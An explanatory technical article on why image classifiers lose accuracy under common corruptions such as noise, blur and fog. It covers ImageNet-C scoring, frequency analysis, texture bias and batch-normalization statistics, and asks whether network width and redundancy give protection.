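# Why image classifiers fail under common corruptions, and whether network width and redundancy protect them

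## Common corruptions, how robustness is scored, and what width and redundancy mean

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. Since the early 2010s, most classifiers have been neural networks trained on large collections of clean photographs. They label new clean photographs with high accuracy, but their accuracy falls, often steeply, when the picture is noisy, blurred, foggy or heavily compressed. Researchers call these degradations common corruptions. No adversary designs them, and they don't change the correct label of the image.

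In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) distorted a photograph that VGG-16, a widely used 16-layer network, had correctly labelled "Persian cat". A mild Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, changed the label to "toy poodle", and weak random noise changed it to "chow-chow". JPEG compression and lower contrast did not change the label. Results were similar across 10,000 photographs and four networks, with accuracy dropping quickly under blur and noise. Under very strong noise (a standard deviation of 90, on pixel values from 0 to 255), the networks averaged less than 20% correct, although people could still recognise the images easily. Dodge and Karam later tested people directly in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017). Their subjects classified blurred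 and noisy images more accurately than the networks did, and at high distortion the subjects' mistakes correlated only weakly with those of the networks.

Why does damage to an image change a network's answer when it hardly affects a person's? Do some networks have built-in protection because many parallel channels hold the same information, so that enough of it survives when the image is damaged?

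The question of whether width and redundancy protect classifiers comes from work by Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024). In *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*, they studied pruning, the removal of weights or channels from a network. In one of their networks, accuracy on corrupted images began to fall once they had removed about 60% of the channels. They inferred that the information needed to cope with corruption is "highly distributed over channels", and that wider networks might therefore be more robust. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) had earlier credited the stability of very large models to "more representations, more redundancy, and more capacity" in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Both teams offered these interpretations after the fact, and neither measured redundancy.

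### Channels, layers, width and depth

A digital colour image consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional network transforms these grids in a series of steps called layers. Each layer contains a set of filters, and a filter is a small block of weights that slides across the grids. At every position it multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. In symbols, the output at one position is

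$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \phi(\mathbf{w}^{T}\mathbf{x} + b),$$

where **x** holds the numbers under the filter, **w** the weights, *b* the constant and φ the nonlinear function. The usual choice of φ replaces negative results with zero. The outputs at all positions form a new grid, with high values wherever the image contains the pattern that the filter matches. That grid is a channel. The next layer takes all the channels of the previous layer as its input.

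Width is the number of channels per layer, and depth is the number of layers. As an example, an invented network sorts pictures of 32 × 32 pixels into ten classes, using 3 × 3 filters throughout. The network halves the height and width of each channel after each of its first two layers. After the third, it averages each channel to a single number, and a last layer turns these numbers into ten class scores. The table lists the number of weights, excluding the constants, in this network and in a version twice as wide.

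| Layer | Grid size | Channels | Weights | Channels, doubled width | Weights, doubled width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 32 × 32 | 3 | – | 3 | – |
| Convolution 1 | 32 × 32 | 16 | 432 | 32 | 864 |
| Convolution 2 | 16 × 16 | 32 | 4,608 | 64 | 18,432 |
| Convolution 3 | 8 × 8 | 64 | 18,432 | 128 | 73,728 |
| Class scores | – | 10 scores | 640 | 10 scores | 1,280 |
| Total | | | 24,112 | | 94,304 |

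Both versions are four layers deep, but the wide one has nearly four times as many weights because each filter in the second and third layers must also cover twice as many input channels. A wide network usually has more weights than the narrow one it is compared with, so any benefit could come from either the width or the extra weights.

A convolution combines information across neighbouring positions and across channels. *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) separates these two functions by leaving the weights that combine positions at their random starting values and training only those that combine channels. As width increased, these networks came to perform as well as fully trained ones. With enough channels, even random filters seem to supply what the later layers need. This result does not establish whether the extra channels help when the image is damaged.

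### What counts as redundancy

Channel redundancy means that the same information can be recovered from several different channels or subsets of channels. Suppose that two of the 64 channels in the small network's third layer respond to pointed ears in the same places. The last layer can then classify images without one of them. But a wide network can lack redundancy at that layer if every channel responds to something different and the label depends on all 64.

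Information described as "distributed" across channels may be copied in each one or divided among them. Copied information survives as long as one channel remains, whereas removing any channel loses part of divided information. Mitra and colleagues observed a loss of robustness after many channels were removed, which fits divided information at least as well as copied information. Class selectivity, which is how much more strongly a channel responds to one class than to the others, is one way to gauge how widely a network spreads its information, but it doesn't by itself show whether that information is copied or divided.

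Redundancy can also lie in the image. A photograph of a cat contains redundant input features, such as ears, whiskers and fur texture, each of which predicts the label without the others. Blur may remove the fur texture but leave the outline of the ears, so a network that relies on both can still use the ears. Whether this happens depends on which cues the image contains and which the network has learned. A narrow network may well use both cues while a wide one uses hundreds of channels for texture. Recent work on vision-language models, which take text as well as images, often uses "redundancy" to mean redundancy of the input; *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026) is an example. A finding about redundant inputs is not evidence about redundant channels without a further argument connecting the two.

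### How the benchmarks are built

Hendrycks and Dietterich gave the field its standard test. They define the corruption robustness of a classifier *f* as its average accuracy over a set *C* of corruptions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,(f(c(x)) = y)\big].$$

Here *x* is an image from the clean distribution *D*, *y* is its correct label, and *c(x)* is the corrupted image. Ideally each corruption would count in proportion to how often it occurs in the world. Adversarial robustness is a worst-case quantity:

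$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,(f(x+\delta) = y).$$

An attacker looks for the change δ that most harms the classifier, within a small size limit *b*. The changes caused by fog or a cheap camera sensor are not chosen to harm the classifier, and they are often much larger than *b*. A classifier that handles one kind of change well may therefore handle the other badly, and researchers commonly report the two results separately. *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026), for instance, tests its networks on common corruptions and, separately, under an attack that adjusts each pixel over ten steps by a total of at most 8/255 of the brightness range.

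To approximate the average case, Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs for 15 types of corruption and applied each at five severities to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, contains 75 corrupted versions of each image, or 3.75 million pictures. They also supplied four extra types of corruption, one per family, so that researchers could tune their methods without using the main test.

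| Family | Main types | Extra type for validation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog | Spatter |
| Digital | Brightness, contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Saturation |

The table follows the grouping in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023). The families are loose. Brightness, for example, varies with daylight and could equally well be classed as weather. Most of the types imitate a physical cause. Shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, impulse noise from bit errors, and zoom blur from a camera moving rapidly towards its subject. Where possible, the programs vary the corruption within a severity level, so that fog, for example, differs from image to image. Hendrycks and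 Dietterich saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has a little compression damage.

CIFAR-10-C applies the same idea to CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. Its 10,000 test images at five severities give 50,000 images per corruption type. Wang and colleagues count 19 types, the fifteen plus the four extras, while Mitra and colleagues use 15, so two papers that both report "accuracy on CIFAR-10-C" may have averaged over different sets of corruptions.

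Researchers must not train on the corruptions in the test. An earlier version of the benchmark paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), already barred training on any of the 75. The rule exists because people can cope with distortions they have never seen, and the benchmark is meant to measure the same ability in networks. Earlier experiments had shown that a network trained on one kind of blur does not become robust to other kinds, so a high score after training on the test corruptions would overstate the network's robustness. Researchers may still train with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with ordinary cropping and mirroring. It is harder to say how different a permitted distortion must be from the tested ones, and some doubts about the benchmark concern this question.

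Mitra and colleagues use "zero-shot natural corruption robustness" to mean accuracy on corruptions absent from training, with no adaptation at test time. The term is easy to confuse with zero-shot classification, in which a vision-language model such as CLIP labels images by matching them to written class names, without training on labelled examples for that task. An ordinary classifier with ten fixed classes can have zero-shot robustness even though it cannot do zero-shot classification.

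### Corruption error and relative corruption error

Corruptions differ in difficulty, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare every network with the same yardstick: AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. Write $E^{f}_{s,c}$ for the share of images that classifier *f* gets wrong under corruption *c* at severity *s*. The corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

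The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this ratio over the 15 types. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition. An mCE of 75% means that, averaged over the types, a network makes three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it gets three quarters of the images wrong.

Dividing by AlexNet's error also gives some corruptions more weight than others. AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise but only 56.5% of images with altered brightness, so a network that cuts its error by ten percentage points lowers its corruption error by about 11 points for noise and about 18 for brightness.

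A network can earn a good mCE simply by being accurate to begin with. The relative corruption error therefore looks at the rise in error from clean to corrupted images:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{f}_{s,c} - E^{f}_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}.$$

The average over the 15 types is the relative mCE. The brackets here follow Wang and colleagues. Hendrycks and Dietterich's original paper prints the formula without them, so a reader might subtract the clean error only once instead of at each of the five severities. Subtracting at every severity is correct, because it gives 110% for ResNet-50 under zoom blur, which matches the original paper's results, while subtracting once would give 83%.

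Suppose a model misclassifies 24% of clean images and, averaged over the severities of one corruption, 60% of corrupted ones, while AlexNet misclassifies 43.5% and 80%. The model's corruption error is 60/80, or 75%. Its relative corruption error is (60 − 24)/(80 − 43.5) = 36/36.5, or about 99%. The model is much more accurate than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption raises its error rate by almost as many percentage points. Real networks behaved similarly, so Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet.

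The relative score is also biased, because it counts percentage points and an accurate model has more of them to lose. AlexNet starts at 56.5% correct, so it could not lose more than 56.5 points even if a corruption destroyed the image completely. The invented model falls from 76% to 40% and keeps just over half of its accuracy, while AlexNet falls to 20% and keeps about a third. Measured by the share of accuracy kept, the invented model is clearly more robust.

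Some researchers don't normalize scores against a baseline model. Mitra and colleagues report mean performance under corruption, which is accuracy averaged over corruption types and severities. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports an unnormalized average error alongside the mCE. It also notes that research groups have processed ImageNet-C in slightly different ways, so small differences in mCE between papers deserve little weight.

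### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) takes clean accuracy out of the comparison in a different way. It describes two hypothetical models. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted test, whose images differ systematically from the training images. The second scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted images, but it drops 14 points where the first drops 5.

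Their solution is to ask how well a model does compared with what its clean accuracy predicts. They collect many standard models, plot accuracy on shifted images against accuracy on clean ones, and fit a curve β. The effective robustness of a model is its distance above that curve:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}(f)\big).$$

The curve is a straight line when both accuracies are on a logit scale, which *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) defines by converting an accuracy *x* to ln(*x*) − ln(1 − *x*). This stretches the ends of the range near 0% and 100%. If the line predicts 45% accuracy on the shifted images for a given clean accuracy and the model reaches 50%, its effective robustness is 5 percentage points. A positive value doesn't guarantee that a change to a model is useful, since the change could lower both accuracies and still lift the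 model above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also check whether accuracy on the shifted images has increased.

Their measurements include a gain in robustness that clean accuracy cannot explain. A standard ResNet-50 scored 76.13% on clean images and averaged 41.59% across their corruptions. A version trained on images altered with the DeepAugment and AugMix methods scored 75.82% and 58.29%. Accuracy under corruption rose by almost 17 points while clean accuracy hardly changed. To show that width protects a network, an experiment would similarly need to find that a wide network beats a narrow one on corrupted images by more than its higher clean accuracy would predict.

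Effective robustness works only where clean accuracy predicts accuracy on corrupted images. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this on CIFAR-10-C in *Accuracy on the Line*. After a rescaling similar to the logit, a straight line explained 99% of the variation in accuracy for fog across 790 models, and 94% for brightness across 519 models. The relationship was much looser for Gaussian noise. Networks with the same clean accuracy can differ widely in accuracy under noise, so the expected accuracy that effective robustness subtracts is much less certain for noise than for fog.

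## Noise, blur and fog as changes in an image's frequencies

Fog changes an image gradually over large areas, while Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently. Spatial frequency measures this difference by counting how many times brightness rises and falls across the image. A sky that darkens slowly towards the horizon has a low spatial frequency, and the individual hairs of a cat's coat have a high one. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) used spatial frequency to explain an earlier finding that training that made networks more accurate on noisy images often made them less accurate on foggy and low-contrast ones.

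### How each corruption changes the spectrum

Any grid of pixel values is a sum of waves of different frequencies and directions. The discrete Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave the image *X* contains:

$$\mathcal{F}(X)[u,v] = \sum_{x,y} X[x,y]\, e^{-2\pi i\,(ux/W + vy/H)}.$$

Here *W* and *H* are the width and height of the image, and *u* and *v* are the numbers of cycles the wave completes across and down it. The result is a complex number. Its absolute value is the wave's amplitude, or strength, and its angle is the phase, which determines where the peaks fall. The squared amplitude is the wave's energy.

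Natural images hold most of their energy at low frequencies because most of their area shows surfaces such as sky, wall or road, where neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Yin and colleagues found this pattern when they averaged the spectra of the CIFAR-10 validation images. They then subtracted each clean image from its corrupted version and computed the spectrum of the difference.

Gaussian noise adds the same energy, on average, at every frequency. Suppose an image has an amplitude of 100 at a low frequency and 2 at a high one, and noise adds a wave of amplitude 5 at each. The noise changes the amplitude at the low frequency by at most 5%, but it is two and a half times as large as the image's own amplitude at the high frequency. Gaussian noise therefore hides fine detail at levels that barely affect the broad layout of the picture.

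Blur multiplies each wave by a factor *k*, which is close to 1 at low frequencies and close to 0 at high ones:

$$\mathcal{F}(C(X) - X) = (k-1)\,\mathcal{F}(X).$$

The difference is small at low frequencies, where *k* − 1 is nearly zero, so a large share of it lies at high frequencies. A loss of contrast moves every pixel towards the average brightness *m* by the same proportion, so that *C(X)* = *m* + *a*(*X* − *m*), with *a* between 0 and 1. Apart from the average itself, every wave then shrinks by the same factor:

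$$\mathcal{F}(C(X) - X) = (a-1)\,\mathcal{F}(X).$$

The change has the same spectrum as the image, so most of its energy is at low frequencies. Fog also acts mainly at low frequencies, because haze varies slowly across a scene. Yin and colleagues use "high-frequency" and "low-frequency" relative to the spectrum of natural images.

### Which frequencies networks depend on

People barely notice the highest frequencies in a photograph, but they help predict the label. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures after removing most of the frequencies. With only the lowest frequencies left, the pictures looked like globs of colour, and a network still labelled over 30% of them correctly. Accuracy reached about 50% when they kept only very high frequencies, even though those pictures looked almost blank to a person. Ordinary training does nothing to stop a network from relying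 on such detail, which noise or blur then ruins at test time.

That experiment establishes what a network can use when it has nothing else. To find out what ordinary networks depend on, Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time to the test images:

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}.$$

*U* is a single wave scaled to a total size of 1, *v* sets its strength, and *r* is +1 or −1 at random. A Fourier heat map shows the error rate for each wave on a grid. On CIFAR-10, with *v* = 4, waves of all but the lowest frequencies caused many errors in a normally trained network. Networks trained with Gaussian noise or on adversarial images resisted high-frequency waves much better but tolerated a smaller range of low-frequency ones. When random noise was confined to the very lowest frequencies, the normally trained network had less than half the error rate of the other two. On ImageNet, some single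 waves of strength 24 cut accuracy to below 10%, although the objects remained recognisable.

### The trade-off between noise and fog

For the comparison on CIFAR-10-C, Yin and colleagues used Wide ResNet-28-10, which has 28 layers and ten times as many channels as the basic version. They compared normal training with adversarial training, training with Gaussian noise, training with a filter in front of the network that kept either low or high frequencies, and training with AutoAugment. AutoAugment is a mixture of image transformations that an automatic search had tuned for accuracy on clean images. They removed its brightness and contrast changes because both are among the test corruptions. Their 15 corruption types include speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost.

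The table lists per cent accuracy on selected corruption types, averaged over the five severities. In the last column, the figure for each corruption comes from networks trained on other corruptions but not on that one.

| | Normal | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter | AutoAugment | All but one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 | 96.9 | 95.5 |
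| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 74.5 | 53.7 | 78.3 | 93.4 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 60.0 | 36.2 | 85.6 | 90.2 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 87.7 | 47.4 | 76.2 | 85.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 89.3 | 64.5 | 88.4 | 94.5 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 86.1 | 72.1 | 84.9 | – |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 91.6 | 62.3 | 70.7 | 93.7 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 92.8 | 96.4 | 94.1 |
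| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 | 88.1 | 94.6 | 90.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 78.1 | 95.3 | 90.2 |
| Average of 15 types | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 67.5 | 86.1 | – |

Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy on shot noise by almost 25 points. It also lowered accuracy by 18 points on fog and 25 on contrast, far more than the drop of under 3 points on clean images could explain. All the networks in the table are equally wide, with many channels, but the normally trained one still failed on nearly half of the images with impulse noise. Changing only the training images changed its accuracy by tens of points.

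This exchange looks better in average accuracy, which rose from 77.3% to 82.9%, than in mCE, which only fell from 100 to 98. Yin and colleagues calculate mCE with the normally trained network as the baseline instead of AlexNet. The error rate under fog nearly tripled, from 10% to 28%, and this increase counts heavily in the mCE because the baseline makes few errors under fog.

The results of adversarial training fit the frequency account less well. Compared with normal training, it lowered accuracy by 5 points on low-contrast images and by 9 points on clean images, so the gap between the two narrowed. The gap widened only on fog, from about 6 points to about 15.

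Filters change the available frequencies more directly than training does. The low-pass filter helped most with blur, as one would expect, since clean and blurred images look more alike once both have lost their fine detail. It helped less with shot noise, probably because it leaves the low-frequency part of the noise in place. The high-pass filter lowered accuracy on every CIFAR-10 test, most of all on noise. On ImageNet, however, it raised accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and on contrast from 44.5% to 49.1%, but lowered it on Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 39.8%.

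AutoAugment largely avoided this trade-off between noise and fog. It raised accuracy on both shot noise and fog, and of all 15 corruption types, only pixelation got worse. So a network can gain accuracy on noise without losing it on fog, at least when its training images vary in many ways.

Results are similar when a network is trained on all corruptions but one and tested on the one held out. Yin and colleagues could run this test for 13 types, and held-out accuracy beat normal training on 12 of them. Some of the largest gains came where similar corruptions stayed in the training set, such as speckle noise when shot noise was held out. Such overlap can also inflate benchmark scores. Fog gained less than a point, even though the training set included changes of brightness and contrast.

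All these methods change the images that reach the network. Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, instead added a term to the training objective that acts on the network's sensitivity. For each image they computed the Jacobian, a map of how much the classification loss changes when each pixel changes slightly, and took its Fourier transform. For one row of amplitudes, from the lowest frequency *M*₁ to the highest *M*ₗ, their score is

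$$B_{\mathrm{low}} = \prod_{i=1}^{l} M_i^{\alpha_i},$$

where the exponents fall in equal steps from 1 to −1. The score rises when sensitivity moves towards low frequencies. It stays the same if every amplitude doubles, because the exponents add up to zero. Rewarding a high score pushes a network towards low frequencies, and reversing the sign pushes it towards high ones. The results below, in per cent, are for a small network on CIFAR-10 with a fast form of adversarial training.

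| | Clean | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards high frequencies | 83.2 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 50.9 |
| No push | 84.8 | 69.4 | 63.0 | 44.1 |
| Pushed towards low frequencies | 79.9 | 76.6 | 56.6 | 42.0 |

Accuracy on noise moves in the opposite direction to accuracy on fog and contrast, as Yin and colleagues would predict. The evidence for this trade-off is stronger when networks are pushed towards high frequencies, because accuracy on fog and contrast rose even though clean accuracy fell slightly. Pushing networks towards low frequencies lowered clean accuracy by 5 points, which could account for much of the loss on fog. Several of these figures also varied by 4 to 7 points between training runs. In networks trained without adversarial images, the low-frequency push raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 48.7% to 54.3% and left accuracy on fog almost unchanged,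 so the trade-off seems to depend on which frequencies the network already relied on.

### Texture and shape

Much of the fine detail in a photograph is texture, such as fur, bark or brickwork. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) proposed that networks recognise objects mainly by texture, whereas people rely on shape. This would help explain why people cope better with damaged images.

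Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they named the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. The team then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures named the shape 81% of the time. It also beat the ordinary ResNet-50 on almost all the distortions tested, including noise and reduced contrast, although it had trained on none of them.

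Blur was the exception. The explanation doesn't easily account for this, because blur removes texture but leaves the broad outline, which a network that relies on shape should be able to use. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the repainted images may contain too much high-frequency detail.

Repainting makes texture useless, but it also gives the training images a much more varied appearance. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated these effects in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes, adding edge maps (black-and-white outlines without texture), repainted pictures, or combinations of the two. All the networks scored about 87% on clean images. The table shows how the networks classified 100 pictures with conflicting shape and texture, and their average accuracy over the 15 ImageNet-C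 corruptions.

| Images added to ordinary photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6 |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

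Edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers, but accuracy on corrupted images fell slightly. The network with the highest accuracy gave only 22 shape answers. Repainted edge maps raised accuracy by 7 points, even though both kinds of edge map counted for a hundredth as much as the photographs in the final stage of training. Low weight therefore does not by itself explain why the plain edge maps failed to help. More shape bias also did not mean more robustness in ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2, or in a ResNet-18 trained on 200 classes.

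Networks do prefer texture, but their protection against corruptions doesn't come from reducing that preference. Mummadi and colleagues credit the variety of styles in the training images, which is consistent with AutoAugment's good results.

### Where frequency fails to predict robustness

Training a network on noise with the same spectrum as a corruption does not necessarily protect it from that corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that matched the average strength of fog at each frequency. The network became more resistant to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in fog fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest severity and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the strongest. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies with fairly little loss of accuracy, but cannot ignore low ones, which carry most of the image's content. A simpler reason may also be that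 the noise copied only the strength of each wave in fog and drew the waves independently, so it did not reproduce the way they combine into a haze.

Chan and colleagues' measurements show an even clearer mismatch for frost and motion blur, which have the same low-frequency score (10.61). Pushing the adversarially trained network towards low frequencies raised its accuracy on motion blur from 65.2% to 72.7% but lowered its accuracy on frost from 77.7% to 70.5%.

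*Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) examined more broadly how well several properties of a network predict its accuracy on shifted images. For one group of measures, the researchers took two images, kept the phases of one and moved its amplitudes in steps towards those of the other. People can usually still recognise the result, because phases carry most of the information about edges. The researchers recorded how erratic a network's predictions were along the way and how soon its label changed. They also ran the reverse test, keeping the amplitudes and moving the phases.

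The ImageNet experiments covered 33 versions of CLIP. Fluctuation under amplitude changes explained 90% of the variation in the models' accuracy under Gaussian noise and 95% under contrast changes and defocus blur, while clean accuracy explained only 60% to 68%. However, the 33 versions are blends of the original and fine-tuned weights of three models, so they provide much less independent evidence than 33 separate models would.

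Among 33 other ImageNet models, the same measure explained 14% of the variation under Gaussian noise and even less under contrast and defocus blur. The point at which the label first changed explained 82% to 93%, although both measures are meant to capture the same kind of sensitivity. For CIFAR-10 networks with many of their weights pruned, no measure explained even half of the variation under Gaussian noise. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues conclude that no single measure works best everywhere, and they describe their results as correlational, not causal.

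Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, report results that conflict with the trade-off itself. Simplicity bias is a network's tendency to fit its training data with simple functions. They measure the network's sensitivity to a band of frequencies by swapping that band between two images, then measure the bias by dividing sensitivity to low frequencies by sensitivity to high ones. To strengthen the bias in a ResNet-50 CLIP model, they replaced its activation function with a smoother one and fine-tuned the model on CIFAR-10. The ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.39, almost entirely because sensitivity to high frequencies fell.

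At severity 3 of CIFAR-10-C, this model's accuracy fell from 38.6% to 26.2% on shot noise, but rose from 93.5% to 94.4% on fog and from 88.9% to 91.4% on contrast. This contradicts the account of Yin and colleagues, under which the model should have become better at noise and worse at fog. A slightly less smooth version, with a ratio of 2.24, scored 38.8% on shot noise. Because the decline was not steady and the accuracies have no error bars, these results are not enough to support a new general rule.

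Differences between architectures don't follow the ratio either. With its usual activation function, the ResNet-101 model had a ratio of 0.57, well below that of ResNet-50, but it classified 55.5% of the images with shot noise correctly. This may be because Chang and colleagues exchange fine detail between real photographs, while random noise doesn't resemble the detail in any photograph and also disturbs low frequencies.

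A spectrum also describes only the image, not how much useful information remains in a network's channels after the image is damaged. Mummadi and colleagues came closer to measuring this in another experiment. They kept all the filters fixed in the network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only the scale and shift that its normalization layers apply to each channel, using one corruption at a time. Accuracy on that corruption rose from 43.0% to 77.3% for Gaussian blur, from 61.3% to 82.7% for speckle noise and from 66.6% to 81.0% for frost.

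These are not fair benchmark scores, because the network was trained on the corruption in the test. But its filters had not changed, so they could already extract enough information from many blurred images to identify the object. The original network misclassified those images because it gave the useful channels too little weight. A wide network with several copies of the same useful signal could fail in the same way.

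## What a corruption does to the signals inside a network

Mummadi and colleagues recovered much of a network's lost accuracy by adjusting only the way it rescales its channels. That step is batch normalization, which most convolutional networks apply after each convolution so that every channel reaches the next layer in a standard range. For a value *x* in a channel, the output is

$$\hat{x} = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

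Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel over all positions in a batch of images, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns. During training, the network computes μ and σ for each batch. At test time it uses averages stored from the training images, so that the predicted label of one image doesn't depend on the others in the batch. These averages fit only images that resemble the training set.

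Suppose a channel's values on clean images follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and let γ be 1 and β be 0. After normalization, half of the values are above zero, and the nonlinear function that follows sets the rest to zero. Now suppose that low contrast turns every value *x* into 0.4*x* + 0.4, which gives the channel a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Normalizing with the stored statistics then produces values with a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Zero is two standard deviations above that mean, so only about 2% of the values stay positive. If the mean and standard deviation are recomputed from the low-contrast values, half of the normalized values are positive, as on clean images.

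The channel has lost no information in this example. A position with the value 3 on the clean image has the value 1.6 at low contrast. The stored statistics turn 1.6 into −0.4, which becomes zero, while fresh statistics turn it into 1, the same as on the clean image. Ten copies of the channel would all output zero too, because they would have the same stored statistics.

Noise is harder to undo because recomputing the normalization statistics only shifts and rescales each channel as a whole, which can't remove an error that varies randomly from one position to the next.

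In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020), Benz, Zhang and colleagues checked whether real corruptions change the statistics. In one layer of a ResNet-50, batches of clean photographs showing different objects produced nearly the same means and variances. These differed more between clean and noisy batches, even when both contained the same photographs. The statistics therefore depend more on the general look of the images than on their content.

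### Replacing only the stored statistics

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, measured how much the outdated statistics reduced accuracy. For each corruption type and severity in ImageNet-C, they ran the corrupted images through a trained network and computed new means and variances, without changing the network's weights or using labels. The mCE of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 62.2%. Every family of networks they tested improved, typically by about 10 points, across 25 models in total.

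Benz and colleagues did much the same with only 32 corrupted images at a time. The table combines results from both teams.

| Network and test | Images used | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | mCE before (%) | mCE after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | 50,000 | 39.2 | 50.7 | 76.7 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | 32 | 39.2 | 48.7 | 76.7 | 64.9 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-C | 32 | 32.9 | 41.8 | 84.7 | 73.7 |
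| Wide ResNet-101, ImageNet-C | 32 | 46.3 | 51.7 | 67.7 | 60.9 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10-C | 32 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 106.4 | 90.7 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10-C | 32 | 78.4 | 86.8 | 73.1 | 44.5 |

Fresh statistics removed well over a third of Wide ResNet-28-10's errors, so its many channels had not protected it from the mismatch. But the mismatch does not generally harm wide networks more than others. On ImageNet-C, the wide network gained less from fresh statistics than the two ordinary ResNets did.

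A handful of images gives unreliable statistics, so Schneider and colleagues also tried blending old and new ones:

$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\mathrm{stored}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\mathrm{new}}.$$

The variance follows the same rule. Here *n* is the number of corrupted images, and *N* sets how many images the stored mean counts for. With *N* = 16, adapting to a single corrupted image lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 71.4%. Without the stored mean, the network needed about eight images to do better than it did with no adaptation.

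These figures identify a fault, but they don't measure zero-shot robustness, because the network has adapted to the corruption in the test. The method relies on every image in a batch having the same corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled together images with different corruption types and severities, updating the statistics barely changed the error rate (61.1% before, 60.9% after). A car driving through an hour of fog could collect suitable images, but not a service that receives unrelated photographs.

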